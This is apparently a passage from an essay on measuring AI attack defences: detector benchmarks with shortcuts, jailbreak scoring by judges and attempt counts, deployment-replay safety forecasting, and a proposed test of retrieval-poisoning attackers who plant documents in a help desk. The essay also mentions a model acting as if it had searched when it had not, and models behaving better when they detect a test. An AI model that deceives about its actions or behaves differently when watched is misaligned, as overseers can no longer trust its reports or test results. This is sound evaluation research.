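A small ε means that the published figures would look nearly the same with or without any one person's data. If each person contributes one request to a table of counts, adding noise from a suitable distribution to each count is enough to provide this protection. The noise needs a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 requests when ε = 1. That hides whether one employee asked about parental leave. But if 10,000 out of a million requests concern tax, the published share will still be within a tiny fraction of a percentage point of 1%.

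Differential privacy therefore protects individuals but leaves the query distribution visible, as its designers intended. An operator who publishes such figures should assume that attackers will read them.

| Protection | What it denies an attacker | What an attacker may still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Text and shares, while the limits hold | Whatever routers, network observers or guesses reveal |
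| Short retention | Old chats and long personal histories | Current wording and shares, after a breach |
| Aggregation | The wording of requests | Shares, and sometimes facts about individuals |
| Differential privacy | Confident conclusions about one person | Shares of common topics, almost exactly |

The same guarantee can apply to the network connection. McDonald and Bar Or mention NetShaper, which adjusts the size and timing of packets at regular intervals so that an observer's view satisfies differential privacy. In that setting the noise does hide the topic of a conversation, because it protects a single stream of packets instead of a total over a million people. It also uses more bandwidth and adds delay, and the operator can choose how much of either to accept.

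## Testing with realistic traffic

Testers who can't see a system's logs have to invent requests or take them from a benchmark. The harmless requests may then differ from the attacks in some incidental way, and a detector can score well by learning that difference.

### Attacks that share a format

Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) describe an extreme case from web security in *Escalate or Close*. They used a public benchmark for programs that screen requests to websites. The benchmark's creators recorded about a million harmless requests while browsing 692 real sites, but its software sends every attack in the same simple request format.

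The researchers trained a classifier that saw only the format, meaning the type of request, the web address and the names of the fields. It couldn't see what the fields contained, so it never read an attack. They scored it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each request a suspicion score, and AUROC is the chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless request, with ties counting half:

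AUROC = P(attack scores higher) + ½ P(scores are equal).

The format-only classifier scored 1.000, on a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is chance. The researchers then inserted each attack into a recorded request, replacing the contents of a single field, so that attacks and harmless requests had the same addresses and field names. The same kind of classifier scored 0.496 on these requests.

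Moving the attacks didn't remove every shortcut, because the benchmark also encodes special characters in a way that browsers rarely do. A simple model that looks at short runs of characters flagged 88% of one family of attacks it had never seen in training, but only 15% once the researchers decoded the characters. The detection rate of a larger language model trained on the same data barely changed. The shortcut therefore inflated the simple model's score more and would have distorted a comparison between the two.

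The harmless requests in a test can also make its results misleading. Jev, a commercial model that Kisielewicz and colleagues tested, rated 0.6% of the recorded browsing requests as more likely than not to be attacks, compared with 91.8% of the harmless requests in a dataset from 2007. The researchers also took recent exploits and replaced the malicious part of each with an ordinary value. Jev flagged 98% of the exploits but also 37% of these harmless versions, so part of its success came from recognising features of exploit requests other than the malicious part.

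Detectors for language models have the same weakness. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on 18 datasets of harmless and malicious prompts. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a classifier could often label a prompt correctly just by recognizing which dataset it came from. On one model, AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but it fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time and tested on that. At the lower score, the classifier ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one about 22 times as often. Across four models, the drop in AUROC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

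### False alarms on real users

An operator also can't use AUROC to choose an alarm threshold. Suppose 2% of harmless requests score higher than every attack and the rest score lower. The AUROC is high, at 0.98, but an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless requests has to set the threshold above every attack, and so catches none.

Operators usually choose the threshold by running the detector on harmless examples, so the threshold depends on which examples they use. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activity. For one detector on Llama 2, they set the threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. It flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts in one collection from real users and 20.0% in WildChat. They used only 200 examples to set the threshold, but chance alone would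 rarely raise the rate from 5% to 20%. WildChat's users aren't typical customers, so the rate elsewhere could be lower.

Training a prompt-injection detector on difficult harmless examples doesn't necessarily stop it from blocking harmless inputs. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that this training nearly eliminated such errors for two detectors in a curated test, but made almost no difference on harmless inputs from outside sources, which were the closest to real traffic.

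A test that uses only strange-looking attacks also won't show whether a detector can catch an attacker who imitates ordinary requests.

### Changing the judge or the number of attempts

How a test scores answers can matter as much as which requests it uses. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight jailbreak attacks on three small models, using the same 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the request into a language with little training data, then translated the answer back. Its success rate was the highest of the eight, at 96.0%, when a program counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but the lowest, at 2.7%, when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing.

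The researchers read 50 of one model's final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so many of the supposed successes were not answers.

The ranking also depended on how many attempts each attack had. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and one that uses a fictional story succeeded on 32%. But the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 answers per request, while the story attack got one. When the researchers limited both to five answers, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and the story attack's rose to 66%. They also gave the rewriting attack fewer starting points, so the number of answers doesn't explain the whole reversal. The study is small, and nobody checked its judges against independent human labels, but differences this large show that an attack success rate means little without the scoring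 rule and the number of attempts.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain how a judge's mistakes carry over into the result. If α is the true success rate, the rate a tester should expect to see is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks on two systems really succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It makes different kinds of mistakes on each, however, and reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. A tester would wrongly conclude that one system was safer.

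### Training on requests like those in the test

Chatbot Arena provides a measured example of how much knowing a source of requests can help, although it involves no attack. On this public website, people type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a widely read ranking. Participating developers can receive some of the prompts, and Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data.

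To see how much such data helps, the researchers trained the same small model three times, for the same number of steps, changing only how much of the training data came from the Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. For each prompt, GPT-4o chose between that version's answer and one from Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested each version on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam.

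| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The exam scores didn't rise, so the gain was specific to Arena-like prompts. Most of the gain came from the first 30%. This resembles the finding that a modest number of example queries gives an attacker much of the benefit, but each version here comes from a single training run.

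In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the experiment doesn't support a claim about Chatbot Arena scores, because ArenaHard is a static benchmark of 500 prompts judged by a language model, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's human rankings, but that figure describes models in general and might not hold for a model trained on the same kind of prompts. LMArena seems right that nobody should read the 26-point gain as a prediction about human votes.

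The experiment is still good evidence that training on data from one source of requests can raise a model's score on other requests from that source. It doesn't isolate the value of knowing what people ask, because Arena data also contains models' answers, and the trained model may have learnt what kind of answer wins. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the design is simple enough for others to repeat.

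### Replaying real conversations

Researchers have used real chats in safety tests for some time. In 2024 the WildTeaming project searched chat logs for tricks that people had used to get forbidden answers, then combined them into new test attacks. This made the attacks more like those of real users. But testers didn't learn from it what a system's ordinary users ask, which someone planting a document would want to know.

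OpenAI now tests unreleased models on ordinary conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have an unreleased model write the next answer. Another model checks the answers for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad answers serves as a forecast of how often users will see them after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

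The researchers compared these forecasts with a benchmark OpenAI already used, made of real prompts that had caused trouble before. OpenAI warns that the benchmark's "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". Among the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered and whose frequency changed by at least half, replaying ordinary conversations correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the difficult prompts.

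A simpler forecast, which assumes that every rate stays the same as for the previous model, did nearly as well. The researchers had predicted that their method would beat it for GPT-5.4. Overall it didn't, because many rates hardly changed. The method was better mainly for the rates that did change, but a developer can't know beforehand which those will be.

Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for how often the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. Rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own recent conversations gave similar errors, so the researchers attribute the errors mainly to differences between the test software and the real service rather than to the mix of requests. They estimate that without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

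Someone testing prompt injection should expect the same difficulty, since the attack depends on the documents, tools and filters around the model. Even with real requests, test results could be very wrong if the copy of the system is unrealistic.

For agents, the researchers had a language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Another model saw a real session and an imitation side by side and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the imitation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code, a record of past tool responses and read-only access to the network.

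Tests built from real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records came from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests. If a model resists attacks better when it detects signs of a test, a standard benchmark will overstate its safety.

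### Conversations left out of the replay

OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow their data to be used for improving models, removed identifying details automatically, and published only overall rates. The main study also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API requests, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file. These exclusions protect users and customers, or reflect technical limits. But many hidden instructions would reach a model through attached files and agents, so the remaining chats are a poor sample for testing that kind of attack.

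Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with the more limited data available to outsiders, using 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data, which is surprisingly good for chats that were two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents as for the rest.

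Replaying ordinary traffic is also a poor way to find rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages and describes the method as a complement to red-teaming. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million has less than a 10% chance of containing an example.

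OpenAI uses language models to search consenting users' conversations for signs that the user has become unhappy. Conversations with such signs are about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of its rules for model behaviour. Testers could find more failures by sampling these conversations more heavily, then correct for the weighting afterwards. Few ordinary users encounter an attacker, though, so to measure attacks, testers have to add the attacks themselves and use real conversations as the surrounding requests.

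### Varying only what the attacker knows

A controlled test could combine these methods to measure how much knowledge of traffic helps attackers. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a fair comparison needs the same definition of success, the same goals and clearly stated conditions, including the attacker's resources and information. This test would vary only the attacker's information about traffic.

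Take a company's help desk that searches a collection of documents. The testers run an isolated copy and choose one target, such as questions about refunds. Each attacker may plant ten documents, with the same harmful aim, the same method and the same computing budget. The method takes 200 example questions as its input, and the attackers get different ones:

- **No information:** questions from general web searches, unrelated to the company.
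- **Synthetic queries:** questions that a language model invents from the company's public description of the help desk and the chosen target.
- **A real sample:** questions about refunds that customers actually asked.

The testers then measure all three attacks on the same held-out questions from real customers. Those questions should come from a later month, because an attacker would also use old logs to prepare for new requests. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the Arena's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Such repeats are part of real traffic and belong in the main result, but a separate score without them would show whether each attack works on new questions.

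| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Synthetic queries minus no information | The value of knowing the system's purpose and guessing |
| Real sample minus synthetic queries | The extra value of seeing what users wrote |
| Real sample minus no information | The combined value of both |
| Real sample minus an equally large sample from a year earlier | The cost of working from old logs |

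Suppose the attacks succeed on 10% of the held-out questions with neither guessed nor real user questions to work from, 40% with guessed questions, and 45% with real ones. Guessing would then add 30 percentage points and real questions only five more, so keeping the logs secret would lower the success rate by about five points for this attack and sample size. If guessed questions raised the rate to only 15%, secrecy would lower it by about 30 points.

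If each attacker gets a separate set of questions, testers need roughly 1,500 per set to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 40% and 45%. Using the same questions for every attacker usually reduces that number. Testers should also repeat the whole process with fresh samples of example questions, because a sample of 200 may happen to be unusually good or bad, and adding test questions won't show how much that affected the result.

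All three attackers must target refunds, so their information can raise only s(q), the chance of success on those questions. In a second round, each attacker could choose the target, and the testers would score the attacks on all the help desk's traffic. An attacker with a random sample of that traffic could then pick a topic that customers often ask about. The additional gain would show how much it helps to know p(q), each question's share of requests.

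To separate the effect of traffic information from the effect of adapting to the defence, the testers would run every version twice, once with a fixed attack method and once with a method the attacker can adjust by practising on the system. With three main levels of information, that makes six combinations. CAISI's red team, which raised attack success from 11% to 81%, had both a sample of tasks and a chance to learn the model's weaknesses, so its result covers only one of the six. The combined effect of the two advantages may not be the sum of their separate effects, since in the GASLITE experiments a sample of questions helped far more once the attacker could also tune the text to the retriever.

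Scoring the same attacks on invented requests would also be useful. If the attacks did much better on these than on real requests, the many published results that rely on invented ones would probably be too high.

The company would have to run this test itself or let trusted researchers work inside its systems. It could publish the percentages without publishing any customer's question.

### Comparing versions on a fixed benchmark

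A static benchmark can't answer these questions, but it is good at showing whether a new version of a system resists the same attacks better than the old one. Live traffic is awkward for this because the requests change along with the system. If an attack's success rates on the old and new versions are s₁(q) and s₂(q), and the traffic changes from p₁(q) to p₂(q), the change in overall success is

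Σ p₂(q) [s₂(q) − s₁(q)] + Σ [p₂(q) − p₁(q)] s₁(q).

The left-hand sum comes from the new version and the right-hand sum from the new mix of requests. On a fixed set of tasks the right-hand sum is zero, so any difference beyond chance comes from the new version.

Changes in traffic can have a large effect on measured misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's life than from one model to the next, though some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions. A developer who compared one month of the old model's traffic with one month of the new model's could easily mistake a change in users' requests for an improvement in safety.

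Replaying the same saved conversations through both versions also removes the problem, and it gives common requests their proper weight. But other researchers can't check the result if the conversations are private. They can rerun a public benchmark years later, and the benchmark can include dangerous situations that almost never occur in ordinary use.

The tasks will eventually become less useful as developers train on similar ones and fixed attacks stop working. Until then, if the attack success rate on a benchmark falls from 12% to 6% with the same judge and the same number of attempts, the new version probably resists those attacks better, though the 6% doesn't predict how often attackers will succeed against its users.
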